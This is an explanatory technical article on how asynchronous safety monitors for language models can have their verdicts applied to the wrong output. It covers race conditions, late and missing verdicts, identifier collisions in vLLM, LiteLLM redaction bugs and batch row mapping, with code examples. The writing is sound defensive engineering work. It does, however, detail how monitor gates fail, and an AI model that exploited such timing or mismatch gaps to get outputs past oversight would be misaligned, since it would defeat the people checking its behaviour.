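# Asynchronous safety monitors and verdicts applied to the wrong output

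## How a verdict can be attached to the wrong output

Companies that deploy large language models usually use a separate safety monitor to check what the model produces. The monitor may be a classifier, another language model, a set of rules or a person. It judges whether an output or action is acceptable and gives a verdict, such as allow, block, redact or a numerical score. A gate then acts on the verdict by releasing the output, withholding it or stopping the action. Product documentation tends to call the monitor and gate together a "guardrail" or "filter", which obscures that the monitor has to send its verdict to the gate.

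A verdict's subject is the exact output, passage or action that the monitor evaluated. The verdict can lose its connection to that subject on the way to the gate. Misattribution happens when the gate applies the verdict to something else. A harmful output can then reach a user even though the monitor flagged it as harmful, because the gate applied the "block" verdict to a different output.

### Why monitors run asynchronously

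In the simplest arrangement, the system produces one output and waits for the verdict before continuing, so the verdict is unlikely to be attached to the wrong output. Cassar and Francalanza (2015), in *On Synchronous and Asynchronous Monitor Instrumentation for Actor-based systems*, call this synchronous monitoring. In asynchronous monitoring, the system puts events in a buffer and continues without waiting, and the monitor processes them later. Cassar and Francalanza tested both kinds on a web server and found that asynchronous monitoring had substantially lower overhead, though it may detect violations late.

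With language models, running the monitor alongside generation mostly saves waiting time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the saving by replaying responses that averaged 160 tokens (words or parts of words) in 16 chunks, with a monitor that takes 36 milliseconds per check. If generation stops for every check, the user waits an extra 16 × 36 = 576 ms. If the monitor judges one chunk while the model writes the next, the extra wait falls to 36 ms, the time taken by the final check. It stays there as long as each chunk takes longer to write than to check. At 160 tokens per second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 ms to write, so the check finishes first. At 320 tokens per second, the chunk is written before the check finishes, and the extra wait rises to 102.5 ms.

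Other monitors are much slower. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a monitor for agents, which are models that act through software tools. The monitor reviews every tool call, a structured request that names a function to run and gives its arguments. It takes 1.57 seconds per step, while the agent takes 3.75. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a median of about 10 seconds per verdict for a monitor that writes out its reasoning before it answers, compared with 68 ms for one that returns only a label. Few products could wait 10 seconds at every check.

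A system can run its monitor asynchronously and still hold output until the verdict arrives. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes a method in which the model starts to answer while the monitor is still checking the request, and the system discards the answer if the request turns out to be unsafe. The gate that holds the output must wait for the right verdict, so the system has to match each verdict to what the monitor checked.

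### Outputs and verdicts as records

"The model's answer" is too vague a description once a system serves many users, retries failed generations and shows text piece by piece. A more exact one treats each output as a record with six fields:

- the request that it answers
- the turn, or its place in the conversation
- the attempt number, since a system may generate an answer again after an error or a block
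- the span, which is a range of characters or tokens, or one tool call among several
- the content, meaning the exact text or arguments
- the policy version, meaning the edition of the safety rules in force

The last field matters because teams version their guardrail rules, as hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* notes, so the same text may pass under one version and fail under the next.

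An output is a record *o* = (request, turn, attempt, span, content, policy), and a verdict is a smaller record *v* = (label, ref), where ref identifies one output. A gate that releases *o* because of *v* is correct when ref matches *o* in all six fields. Correct here means only that the verdict belongs to the output, so a correct gate will still release harmful text if the monitor gave that text the wrong label. A full gate design needs further conditions, such as what to do when no verdict arrives.

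Real verdict records can lack some of the information needed to match a verdict to its output. Microsoft's *Content filtering* documents the messages that its Azure OpenAI service sends when the filter runs asynchronously. Each fragment of generated text carries an identifier for the completion it belongs to. The verdict comes in a separate message with category labels, an index for the candidate answer, and start and end positions (44 and 198 in one sample). In that sample, the "id" field is an empty string, and there is no field for an attempt or a policy version. An application can infer the request from the connection if it reads one stream per connection, but it has to add the identifier itself if it merges several streams into one queue.

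### Three outputs and one queue

Suppose a service sends outputs A, B and C, for three different users, to a monitor at the same time. The monitor takes 300 ms to check A, 100 ms to check B and 200 ms to check C. It correctly labels A harmful and B and C harmless. The gate queues the outputs in the order A, B, C and applies each verdict, as it arrives, to the output at the head of the queue.

| Time | Verdict that arrives | Output at the head of the queue | Action of the gate |
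|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | allow (for B) | A, harmful | releases A |
| 200 ms | allow (for C) | B, harmless | releases B |
| 300 ms | block (for A) | C, harmless | blocks C |

The gate releases A, the only harmful output, 200 ms before A's own verdict exists. It then blocks C, even though C's "allow" arrived 100 ms earlier. B's user gets the right result only by luck, because the gate applied C's verdict to B. None of the three outputs gets its own verdict, so if exactly one is harmful, whichever one it is, it gets an "allow" and is released.

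The same code would have worked correctly if the monitor had taken 100 ms to check A, 200 ms to check B and 300 ms to check C. The fault is therefore a race condition, meaning that whether it appears depends on which of two concurrent operations finishes first. MITRE's *CWE-362*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates race conditions with a bank account. Two transfers, of 80 and of 1, both read a balance of 100 before either has saved a new one. The transfer of 1 saves last and overwrites the other's result, so the account ends at 99 instead of 19.

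The latencies of A, B and C are hypothetical, but a spread that wide is realistic. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that a small classifier had a median latency of 41 ms and a 99th percentile of 326 ms on 100 prompts. Suppose a service sends such a monitor one output every 50 ms. If one check takes 326 ms and the others take 41 ms, the next five verdicts arrive before the slow one. A gate that matches verdicts to outputs by order of arrival will assign all six to the wrong outputs, then match correctly again from the seventh.

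### The four mismatches

Comparing a verdict's reference with the output that the gate acts on, field by field, gives four kinds of mismatch.

A verdict reaches the wrong request when the request or the turn differs, as it did for A, B and C.

A verdict can be matched to the right request but applied to the wrong part of the output if positions are counted inconsistently. Microsoft's asynchronous verdicts count positions from the beginning of the prompt, but its groundedness check, which tests whether the source material supports the answer, gives positions within the completion, such as 27 to 127. If the prompt were 100 characters long, a program that counted those positions from the beginning of the prompt would mark the last 73 characters of the prompt and the first 27 of the completion, missing the flagged passage entirely.

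With agents, a verdict can be attached to the wrong action. One turn may contain several tool calls, so an approval for one call can let another run even when the approval is matched to the right request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of an agent pausing for permission to cancel order 123. If the gate recorded only that a person had approved a cancellation, it could apply that approval to a call to cancel order 124. For sensitive security work, OpenAI advises developers to show the reviewer the exact proposed action.

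In the last kind, the wrong version, the verdict belongs to the right place in the right conversation, but the attempt, the content or the policy has changed since the monitor checked it. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that input rails that alter the text can give wrong results when they run in parallel, because of race conditions. ("Rail" is NVIDIA's word for a guardrail.) If one rail masks a phone number while another checks the original message, the second rail's verdict applies to a message that the model never receives.

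Content can change during the check-to-use gap, the interval between checking something and acting on it. Security engineers call the resulting weakness time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. In the standard example from MITRE's *CWE-367*, a program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker can make the name point to a different file. The check was correct for the original file, but the program opens the new one because only the name links the two steps.

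Researchers have measured this gap in language-model agents, though for the agent's own checks on its surroundings rather than for safety verdicts. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) judged that 56 of 66 agent tasks contained a step that relied on something the agent had read earlier and that could have changed since. In a simulated Slack workspace, the two tool calls in a vulnerable pair were 1.7 seconds apart on average. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work that found the same race across ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action. An asynchronous monitor that takes a second or more per step leaves a gap of similar size.

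### Late, missing and mistaken verdicts

A harmful output in front of a user is not proof of misattribution. There are other possible causes, and they need different repairs.

A late verdict is attached to the right item, but only after the gate has released or executed it. In the agent toolkit that OpenAI's *Guardrails* documents, checks on user input run in parallel with the model by default, so the model may already have run tools by the time a check triggers. If one of those tools sent an email, the verdict cannot undo it, even though it concerns the right input. Text can also be released before its verdict arrives. OpenAI warns in its streaming guidance that content in breach of policy may appear briefly before a guardrail triggers, and Microsoft's *Content streaming* lists this under "expected behavior" for the asynchronous filter.

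Sometimes a verdict never arrives. According to the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes with a normal HTTP 200 status and the text goes out unfiltered. The only sign is an error object inside the response, so an application that checks only the status code will treat unchecked text as approved. In a gate that matches verdicts to outputs by order of arrival, a missing verdict also causes misattribution, which lasts longer than the misattribution caused by a slow verdict. If output A's verdict never arrives, B's verdict is applied to A, C's is applied to B, and every later verdict is applied to the output before its own until someone resets the queue.

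In a classifier error, the verdict arrives in time and applies to the right output, but its label is wrong. Across five benchmarks, Yu and colleagues' monitor wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of safe responses at some point during streaming.

Researchers also use "late" for something closer to classifier error. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) ran their largest monitor on 813 unsafe responses. In 92.6% of cases, the first alarm came by the end of the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe. In 2.5% it came after that sentence, and in 4.9% it never came. These figures measure position in the text, not clock time. In the 2.5% group, the classifier passed the unsafe sentence and flagged the response only further on, so a faster connection would not have helped.

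### Why misattribution is hard to see

With A, B and C, every component worked as designed. The monitor returned three accurate labels, the network delivered them, and the gate carried out each one. The logs would show three checks and three verdicts, with no errors.

The totals look right as well. The monitor issued two allows and one block, and the gate carried out two releases and one block. The totals match whenever the gate uses each verdict exactly once, because shuffling verdicts does not change how many there are of each kind. Suppose *H* outputs are harmful, an accurate monitor issues *H* blocks, and *x* of those blocks land on harmful outputs. Then *H* − *x* harmful outputs are released and *H* − *x* harmless ones are blocked, so the two errors cancel in the count. The hamel.dev page describes teams that log every trigger and watch the rates. This is a sensible way to catch a rule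 that triggers too often, but swapping verdicts leaves the rates unchanged.

Most swaps also do no visible damage. In NVIDIA's example of speculative generation, 2% of requests are unsafe. If the same share of outputs is harmful and an output receives the verdict of an unrelated one, the result is wrong only when exactly one of the two is harmful. The chance of that is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 3.9%, so roughly 96% of misattributed verdicts still lead to the right result. However, a harmful output that receives an unrelated verdict is released 98% of the time.

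The few visible failures are then hard to tell from ordinary classifier errors. In 10,000 outputs with 200 harmful ones, misattributing 1% of verdicts would release about two harmful outputs and block about two harmless ones. A monitor with the false-positive rate that Yu and colleagues measured would wrongly block about 726 harmless outputs in the same set, although a benchmark rate may not carry over to ordinary traffic. An engineer who looks into a complaint will reasonably suspect the classifier first. Running the monitor on the harmful text again helps little, because it returns "block", as it did the first time.

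A test that sends one output at a time cannot reproduce the problem, because a single verdict cannot arrive out of order. Sending many outputs at once may expose the fault, but MITRE cautions that black-box testing, which observes a program only from outside, cannot detect races with very narrow timing windows.

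## Matching verdicts to requests when replies arrive out of order

A service that sends several outputs to a monitor must match each verdict to its output. Programs generally do this using the order in which replies arrive, each reply's position in a list, a variable that different parts of the program share, or a correlation identifier, which is a value sent with the request and returned with the reply.

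Matching verdicts to requests by arrival order works only if replies return in the order the requests went out and the program reads exactly one reply per request. Matching by list position works even when replies are slow, but it fails if the program drops an entry from only one of the two lists. A shared variable holds one value at a time, so it works until two requests overlap. Matching by identifier avoids these problems, provided no two requests share an identifier while any part of the system is still working on either.

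Most of the documented failures involve other data that has to stay with its request, such as account details, generated text or records of redacted names. Verdicts pass through the same kinds of queues, connections and tables, so they could be matched to the wrong request in the same ways.

### Arrival order and list position in Python

Python's asyncio library lets one program wait for many operations at once. `asyncio.as_completed` provides results as the operations finish, while `asyncio.gather` returns a list of results in the order of the inputs. The program below uses both on outputs A, B and C from the earlier example, with the same delays.

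```python
import asyncio

DELAY = {"A": 0.3, "B": 0.1, "C": 0.2}

async def check(output):
    await asyncio.sleep(DELAY[output])
    return "block" if output == "A" else "allow"

async def main():
    outputs = ["A", "B", "C"]

    wrong = {}
    replies = asyncio.as_completed([check(o) for o in outputs])
    for output, reply in zip(outputs, replies):
        wrong[output] = await reply

    verdicts = await asyncio.gather(*[check(o) for o in outputs])
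    right = dict(zip(outputs, verdicts))

    print(wrong)   # {'A': 'allow', 'B': 'allow', 'C': 'block'}
    print(right)   # {'A': 'block', 'B': 'allow', 'C': 'allow'}

asyncio.run(main())
```

The function `zip` pairs items from two sequences by position. B's check finishes first, so `zip` pairs B's verdict with A's output. Python raises no error because there are three outputs and three verdicts.

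The version with `gather` is correct but slower for some users. It returns nothing until the slowest check has finished, so B's user waits 300 ms for a verdict that was ready after 100 ms. Verdicts can also be mismatched when a check fails. With `return_exceptions=True`, `gather` puts the error in the failed check's place in the list. If A's check fails and the programmer removes errors before pairing, only two verdicts remain, so `zip` gives B's verdict to A, C's verdict to B, and none to C. Calling `zip` with `strict=True` makes Python raise an error when the lengths differ.

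Returning each output together with its verdict avoids both problems:

```python
async def labelled(output):
    return output, await check(output)

for reply in asyncio.as_completed([labelled(o) for o in outputs]):
    output, verdict = await reply
```

The gate can now release B after 100 ms, regardless of the order in which verdicts arrive. Matching a verdict to its request is easy inside one program, because the function still has its own input when the verdict comes back. If the monitor runs on another machine, the matching also depends on the code that manages the network connection, which may match replies to requests by order.

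### The ChatGPT incident of March 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see titles from other people's chat histories. It traced the fault to redis-py, a Python library for communicating with Redis, the data store where ChatGPT's servers cached user information.

The library kept a pool of open connections and lent one to each request. On a connection, requests and replies behaved as two queues. The caller put its request into the first queue, took the next reply from the second and returned the connection to the pool. Nothing in this exchange checked that the reply belonged to the request. The fault then developed as follows:

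1. The server sent a request for user A's data over a connection.
2. Something cancelled that request before the server had read the reply.
3. The connection went back to the pool with A's reply still to be read.
4. A request for user B's data borrowed the same connection and took the next reply, which was A's.

If the connection stayed open, the next caller to borrow it would read B's reply. When a verdict is left unread, earlier verdicts are applied to later outputs, which is the reverse of the missing-verdict case described earlier.

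Most of these mix-ups ended in a server error, and the user had to try again. But sometimes the leftover reply had the data type the caller expected, and the server accepted another user's data as valid. According to the blog selfboot.cn (2023), a developer had publicly reported the library fault on March 17 as redis-py issue 2624. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI introduced a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which gave every connection a small chance of returning the wrong data.

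OpenAI found that the bug may have exposed payment-related information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. Some subscription confirmation emails went to the wrong users, and the first message of a new conversation may have appeared in someone else's history. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached another person, because someone would have had to open one of the misdirected emails or visit the subscription page during those hours.

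The incident misrouted personal data, but a safety monitor that replied over the same kind of connection could have its verdicts matched to the wrong requests, and this would be harder to notice. ChatGPT's servers requested several types of data from Redis, so a misplaced reply often had the wrong type and caused an error. Verdicts usually all have the same type, so a misplaced "allow" looks the same as a correct one.

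OpenAI's repairs included an extra check that cached data belonged to the user who had requested it. A gate can make a similar check only if the monitor returns an identifier with each verdict, since "allow" alone does not show which request it answers. When a gate abandons a check, as it may routinely do when a user closes a page or a time limit runs out, it should either close the connection or read the leftover verdict and discard it.

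### A separate queue for each request

vLLM-Omni, an open-source system for running models that handle text, audio and images, had a similar fault in its own code. In December 2025, the contributor Bounty-hunter (2025), in *[Feature] Send response with request id*, explained that replies to concurrent requests could get mixed up. The project merged the repair, pull request 301, on December 16. (A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code.)

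The repair creates a queue for each request. A single loop receives all the replies and uses the request identifier on each one to put it in the matching queue. The code that made the request waits on its own queue, so it cannot pick up a reply meant for another request. If a request is cancelled and its queue no longer exists, the loop can discard any reply that arrives for it.

Bounty-hunter tested the change by asking for introductions to Huawei, Beijing, Wuhan and Shenzhen at the same time. All four answers were about the right subject. The total time also fell from 789 to 642 seconds, because the new code let requests overlap at different stages of processing. A swap would have been obvious because each answer names its subject, whereas four bare "allow" verdicts would have looked the same in any order. Still, one successful run with four requests cannot rule out a race condition that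 occurs only rarely.

Although this case involved generated answers rather than verdicts, the same design would work for a monitor as long as no two active requests share an identifier.

### Duplicate identifiers in vLLM

vLLM, the engine on which vLLM-Omni builds, lets clients supply their own request identifiers. This helps operators compare vLLM's logs with those of related services. But vLLM also used the client's identifier internally, as the key under which its components stored data about the request. If two active requests had the same identifier, those components could confuse them.

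Identifiers collided when vLLM's benchmarking tool began to send them and several copies of the tool, running at once, sent the same ones. A company could make the same mistake with a monitor if each of its servers numbered outputs from 1. Identifiers for human approvals of an agent's tool calls can also collide.

vLLM did check for duplicates. Its frontend, the part that receives requests and returns results, kept a table of active requests and refused a new one whose identifier was already there. In December 2024, a contributor to vLLM (2024) proposed in pull request 11036 that such a request should get error 400, which signals a mistake by the client, instead of error 500, which signals a fault in the server. However, the frontend could delete a request from its table while the engine, the part that runs the model, was still working on it.

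Mark McLoughlin, who wrote the eventual fix, listed three race conditions that made the check fail. His commit message appears in the discussion of an earlier attempted fix by hidva (2025), in *[Bugfix][Frontend] Fixed issue where requests with duplicate request IDs might be sent*.

- **Cancellation.** The frontend deleted a cancelled request from its table and only then told the engine to stop. A new request with the same identifier could pass the check between those two steps.
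- **Asynchronous scheduling.** vLLM can plan its next step while the model is still computing the current one. A new request could therefore enter the schedule while the model was finishing an older request with the same identifier.
- **Split processing.** Some operators use one engine to read prompts and another to write answers. The first engine has to keep its intermediate results until the second collects them, which can be long after the frontend has deleted the request.

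hidva reproduced the cancellation race by inserting a 13-second pause between the two steps. The engine expects to receive "add the first request", "abort it" and "add the second". With the pause, the second "add" can arrive before the "abort". The engine then has two requests under one name, and an abort message that could refer to either. A maintainer agreed that this was a race condition, and another was willing to merge the repair. The tests kept failing, though, and GitHub closed the pull request automatically in November 2025 after months without activity.

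All three races had the same cause. The check showed only that the frontend had finished with an identifier, but other components might still be using it. A gate faces the same problem if it reuses an identifier after a timeout. The monitor may still be checking the old output, and its verdict will then arrive with an identifier that now belongs to a new output.

### Random suffixes and the chance of a collision

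McLoughlin's pull request 27987 avoided all three races with one change. vLLM now adds eight random characters to every client-supplied identifier and uses the longer version internally. It also stores the original identifier so that it can return results under that name. vLLM listed the change in its release notes for version 0.14.0. The same release turned on asynchronous scheduling by default, which would otherwise have exposed more users to the second race.

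Each of the eight characters has 16 possible values, so there are N = 16⁸, or about 4.29 billion, suffixes. Among *k* requests there are roughly *k*²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in N chance of getting the same suffix. The chance of at least one collision is therefore about *k*²/2N while that number is small. McLoughlin worked out the result for 10,000 simultaneous requests that all share one client identifier:

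10,000² / (2 × 4,294,967,296) ≈ 0.0116, or 1.16%

With 100 such requests, the chance falls to about 1 in 860,000. Requests with different client identifiers do not count towards *k*, because their full names differ even if their suffixes match. McLoughlin judged eight characters to be enough, since a client would have to behave very strangely to have 10,000 requests in progress under one name.

Verdicts stored for later lookup may need longer suffixes. In vLLM, *k* includes only the requests in progress at one time. If a company keeps verdicts for a month, *k* includes every verdict stored under the same client identifier in that month. With 100,000 of them, the approximation gives more than 100%, but the more accurate formula, 1 − e^(−*k*²/2N), gives about a 69% chance of a collision.

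vLLM keeps a list of the internal identifiers that belong to each client identifier. If a client cancels by its own identifier, vLLM cancels every request on the list. This rule is reasonable for cancellation because, at worst, it stops some requests unnecessarily. It would be dangerous for verdicts, because one "allow" could release every output on the list. A gate in such a system should match verdicts by the internal identifier.

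### Components that relied on the old identifier

The random suffix broke a part of vLLM that also used the identifier to coordinate transfers between engines. When one engine reads prompts and another writes answers, a component called a connector moves the intermediate results between them. In February 2026, eicherseiji (2026), in *[Bugfix][KV Transfer] Use kv_transfer_params for P2pNcclConnector coordination*, explained that one connector stored a network address inside the request identifier and extracted it by matching a text pattern. The connector also needed both engines to use the same identifier. Once each engine added its own random suffix, the identifiers no longer matched and the transfer failed.

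The proposed solution, pull request 33947, separates the two purposes. The engine that reads the prompt returns its address and internal identifier in separate fields, and a proxy passes them to the engine that writes the answer. Another developer suggested a smaller change, removing the suffix inside the connector. The maintainers preferred the redesign, but the pull request was still open in March 2026.

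In the meantime, vLLM gained a setting that turns the random suffixes off. According to a warning in its code, duplicate identifiers may then cause "subtle correctness errors". vLLM describes the setting as temporary, although the August 2026 documentation still includes it. An operator who turns it on to keep an old connector working loses the protection against duplicates. A safety system could have similar trouble if a dashboard or log parser extracts a customer's name from a verdict's identifier, because any change to the identifier would break that tool.

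### Guardrail data stored in the wrong place

Some guardrails have to remember something from the start of a request until its end. If the program keeps that information in a variable that several requests share, one request can overwrite what another still needs:

```python
class Gate:
    async def release(self, output):
        self.verdict = await check(output)
        await write_log(output)
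        if self.verdict == "allow":
            send(output)
```

Suppose one `Gate` object handles every request. It receives "block" for output A, stores it in `self.verdict`, and starts to write a log entry. While it waits for the log, an "allow" for another output arrives and overwrites `self.verdict`. When the code for A resumes, it reads "allow" and sends A. Storing the verdict in a local variable, `verdict`, prevents this because each call then has its own copy.

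LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to models from many companies, had trouble with this kind of storage in a redaction guardrail. The guardrail finds personal data with a tool called Presidio, replaces each name or phone number with a placeholder before the prompt goes to the model, and records the original in a redaction map. It then uses the map to restore the originals in the model's answer. Using the wrong map would alter the wrong output, just as using the wrong verdict would.

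In March 2026, firestaerter3, in *fix(presidio): PII token round-trip masking/unmasking for Anthropic native API*, found that LiteLLM created two guardrail objects for each request. One replaced personal data in the prompt with placeholders and kept the map between them in its own memory. The other processed the answer but had no access to that map, so users received placeholders instead of their own data. The proposed fix, pull request 23037, copied the map into a record that is passed along with the request.

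The contributor, firestaerter3, closed that pull request and replaced it two weeks later with number 24291, *fix(presidio): PII token round-trip masking/unmasking*, which also corrected an unrelated error in character positions. An automated code reviewer pointed out the opposite danger in the new code, which still wrote the map to the guardrail object first. If one object served many requests, their maps would mix, and request A's answer could be restored with request B's data.

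firestaerter3 responded by writing each entry directly into the request's own record. The reviewer then noticed that a later line replaced that record with everything the guardrail object had accumulated, including entries from other requests. It also found that if the record was missing, the code would redact the prompt without saving the originals or logging a warning. The pull request was still open in late March 2026. The random suffixes on the placeholders would make an accidental match between two requests unlikely, but it is safer to keep the maps apart in the first place.

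### Redaction meant only for the logs

LiteLLM has another setting, `logging_only`, that should redact the stored logs without changing the live conversation. On June 15, 2026, a user reported in issue 30447 that it also altered the answers people received. The project closed the issue the next day, alongside a pull request whose title mentioned only the live request, not the response.

The problem was still there in August. In *Mask PII at the gateway*, Fernandes followed LiteLLM's documented setup for redacting logs and got a redacted reply. A second tutorial by Fernandes, *Clean traces, untouched answers*, traced the cause in LiteLLM's code. When the guardrail checks both prompts and answers, which is the default according to LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, the gateway sets up a separate function for each. The prompt function follows `logging_only`, but the answer function has a fixed setting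 that makes it run before the answer reaches the user.

A redacted answer could also mean that the model had received a redacted prompt. To rule this out, Fernandes asked the model for only the first letter of Maria Alvarez's first name. It answered "M", so it had received the real name, and the guardrail had redacted only the answer.

All the identifiers were correct, and the guardrail found personal data in the right answer to the right request, but it changed the user's copy when it should have changed only the log's copy. The two copies match in all six fields of the output record, so to detect the error, a gate must also check where each copy is going.

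Checking only prompts left the user's answer unchanged, but the log still contained the real name because the model had repeated it. Fernandes got both the answer and the log right by redacting after the answer had gone to the user. The code also had to copy the answer before redacting it. Otherwise the logging code would have altered the same object in memory that the user's side of the program was using.

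### Custom identifiers in batch interfaces

A company that does not need verdicts immediately can send thousands of outputs to a monitor in one batch and collect the results later. Such a batch is a collection of separate requests, unlike a batch inside a running model, where each request occupies a row in an array. According to the documentation for OpenAI's Batch API and Anthropic's Message Batches API, results may come back in a different order from the requests. Both companies require the client to give each request a `custom_id`, which is returned with the result.

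Because results can arrive out of order, matching them by line number would be unsafe even if every check succeeded. OpenAI's interface puts failed requests in a separate error file, so the results file can also have fewer lines than the input. A program should look up each result by its `custom_id`, then compare the identifiers it sent with those it received. Any identifier without a result belongs to an output that still has no verdict.

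A `custom_id` needs to be unique only within its batch, so two batches can both number their requests from 1. If the company then puts both sets of results into one table, different requests will share an identifier, as happened with the copies of vLLM's benchmarking tool. The client can prevent this by including the batch, request, turn and attempt in the identifier, which also keeps the verdict on a failed first attempt separate from the verdict on the answer that replaced it.

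## Batched inference: which row belongs to which request

Identifiers keep a verdict matched to its request as both pass between programs. Inside the program that runs a model, however, most data sits in arrays, which have row numbers instead of identifiers. The program has to track which row belongs to which request, and this mapping changes as requests enter and leave the batch.

### Continuous batching

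Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most language models, are efficient only when they work on many requests at once. An inference engine such as vLLM therefore groups requests into a batch and gives each request a batch row, a temporary slot in the arrays of the computation. With continuous batching, requests can join or leave the batch after every generated token, so short answers don't have to wait for long ones to finish.

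*Scheduling in inference engines*, a guide to vLLM's code, explains that before each forward pass (one run of the model over the current batch), the scheduler lists the requests to process and the number of tokens for each. A request leaves the batch when its answer is complete or the client cancels it. If memory runs out, vLLM may also remove an unfinished request. By default, it discards the work done on that request and starts it again later, possibly in a different row. A row number therefore identifies a request for only one step.

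### Scores read with the wrong row map

Suppose an engine is writing answers to four requests, P, Q, R and S, and a monitor scores every answer after each step. Scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the gate blocks anything above 0.5. The scores for step 10 take a moment to come back, and the engine prepares step 11 in the meantime. Q has finished, so the engine moves S from the last row into Q's empty one. The gate then reads the old scores with the new row numbers:

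| Request | Row at step 10 | Its own score | Row at step 11 | Score the gate reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Q | 1 | 0.03 | finished | none |
| R | 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.04 |
| S | 3 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.03 |

The monitor's verdict on S was correct, but the gate reads Q's score from row 1 and lets S continue. P and R get the right scores only because they stayed in the same rows. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the totals of blocks and releases still matched. Here the monitor issued one block and the gate carried out none, so comparing the counts would expose the fault.

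If a fifth request, T, were waiting, it would get the wrong score instead of S. vLLM puts new requests into empty rows before it moves any old ones, so T would take row 1 and S would stay in row 3. S would then get its own score, and T would get Q's score before the monitor had checked any of T's text.

The solution is to keep each set of scores together with the row map from the same step:

```python
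for request_id in current_requests:
    old_row = rows_at_step_10.get(request_id)
    if old_row is None:
        hold(request_id)                  # no score yet
    else:
        apply(scores_at_step_10[old_row], request_id)
```

The saved map must be a real copy, or moving S in the live map would also move S in the saved one.

vLLM uses this method for generated tokens. Under asynchronous scheduling, it writes −1 as a placeholder for each token that has not arrived yet. When the tokens arrive, the code looks up each request in the previous step's map and takes the token from the old row. It also deletes a request from the old map when that request leaves the batch, so a new request with the same identifier cannot pick up its token.

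Moving a request to another row can also cause errors. To move S into row 1, vLLM copies about twenty items, including the text so far, its length, the sampling temperature and any forbidden words. If a developer added a safety score for each row but forgot to update the function that moves requests, S would end up with Q's score. vLLM stores some settings under the request's identifier, so they do not have to move, and it would be safer to store verdicts the same way.

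### How vLLM matches grammar masks to rows

vLLM faces the same matching problem with grammar masks. A client can require an answer in a fixed format, such as JSON. At each step, the engine works out which tokens would keep the answer valid, records them in a mask, and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity so that the model cannot choose it. AWS Neuron's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling*, which documents a version of vLLM for Amazon's AI chips, explains that the mask has one bit per token, with 1 for "allowed". Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens fits into 4,008 integers of 32 bits, or about 16 KB per row.

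A grammar mask restricts the form of one request's answer. A separate component computes the mask, so the engine has to attach it to the right row of the batch. A safety verdict judges content rather than form, but if it were computed outside the batch, it would need the same mapping from request to row.

Pham, Bryant and colleagues (2025), in *[V1][Core] Support for Structured Outputs*, introduced a design in which the scheduler computes the masks and sends them to the code that runs the model on the GPU. vLLM merged it in March 2025 as pull request 12388. The scheduler and the GPU code may order requests differently, so the GPU code has to rearrange the masks. In April, vLLM merged pull request 14702, in which benchislett (2025) made the scheduler send masks only for requests that have a grammar. After that, a mask's row number could differ from its request's batch row even if both components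 used the same order.

The scheduler sends a list of request identifiers with the masks. A code comment that Hill, in *[Minor] Add some clarifying comments to recent changes*, added to vLLM specifies that the identifiers are in the same order as the mask rows. Suppose only S and Q need JSON, and the scheduler lists S first:

```python
batch_ids = ["P", "Q", "R", "S"]    # order of the output rows
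masked_ids = ["S", "Q"]             # order of the mask rows

row_of = {name: row for row, name in enumerate(batch_ids)}
mapping = [row_of[name] for name in masked_ids]

print(mapping)    # [3, 1]
```

The engine applies mask row 0 to output row 3, which belongs to S, and mask row 1 to output row 1, which belongs to Q. A request can have several mask rows when the engine guesses several tokens ahead (speculative decoding), and vLLM's code handles this case too.

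### When the two lists differ

If the masks are in the order S, Q but the list is in the order Q, S, the mapping becomes [1, 3] and each request gets the other's mask. vLLM checks that the number of masks equals the length of the mapping, but both are 2, so the check passes. The library that applies the masks can't detect the swap either because, according to XGrammar's *Bitmask Operations*, it receives row numbers, which don't identify the request.

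A request can also have a mask but no longer be in the batch. One of vLLM's mapping functions stops with an error in this case, because it cannot find the request's identifier. Another, in a vLLM version from June 2026, skips the request without an error. It still moves past that request's mask rows, because otherwise every later request would get a mask meant for an earlier one.

The opposite case is a request that needs a mask but is missing from the list. The June 2026 function first fills every row with −1, which in binary is all ones and allows every token, so this request would run without any restriction. That default makes sense for grammar masks, because many requests have no grammar, but for safety verdicts it would release every output whose verdict is missing. A safety gate should instead fail closed, which means withholding an output when its verdict is missing, late or mismatched.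 AWS Neuron similarly rejects requests for a fixed format when an operator has turned off grammar support, because an unrestricted answer would break the contract with the client.

vLLM reuses the same mask array at every step, so a row may still hold another request's old mask. If a request does not currently need a restriction, vLLM's scheduler overwrites its row with "allow everything". In large batches, several threads can fill the array at once, but each receives the row number with the grammar, so the order in which they finish does not matter.

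### Documented errors with grammar masks

Developers have found several faults of this kind. The discussion of a pull request by shen-shanshan (2025), in *[Structured Output][Refactor] Move apply_grammar_bitmask() method from ModelRunner to structured output utils* lists two earlier fixes. Pull request 22896 corrected the masks in batches that mixed requests with and without a grammar. Pull request 22963 fixed a misalignment that blocked the wrong tokens and produced invalid numbers in the model's scores. vLLM merged both, and its 0.10.2 release notes also list new tests for mixed batches.

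shen-shanshan's own change, merged in September 2025, dealt with duplicated code. Each hardware platform had its own copy of the mapping function. After benchislett changed the layout of the masks, the version of vLLM for Huawei's Ascend chips still had the old function and failed with an index error. Its developers made repairs in July and August. shen-shanshan then moved vLLM's function into a shared file, so that platforms would not need separate copies. An index error is at least visible. If the old function's row numbers had stayed within the array, it could have applied the wrong masks without any error.

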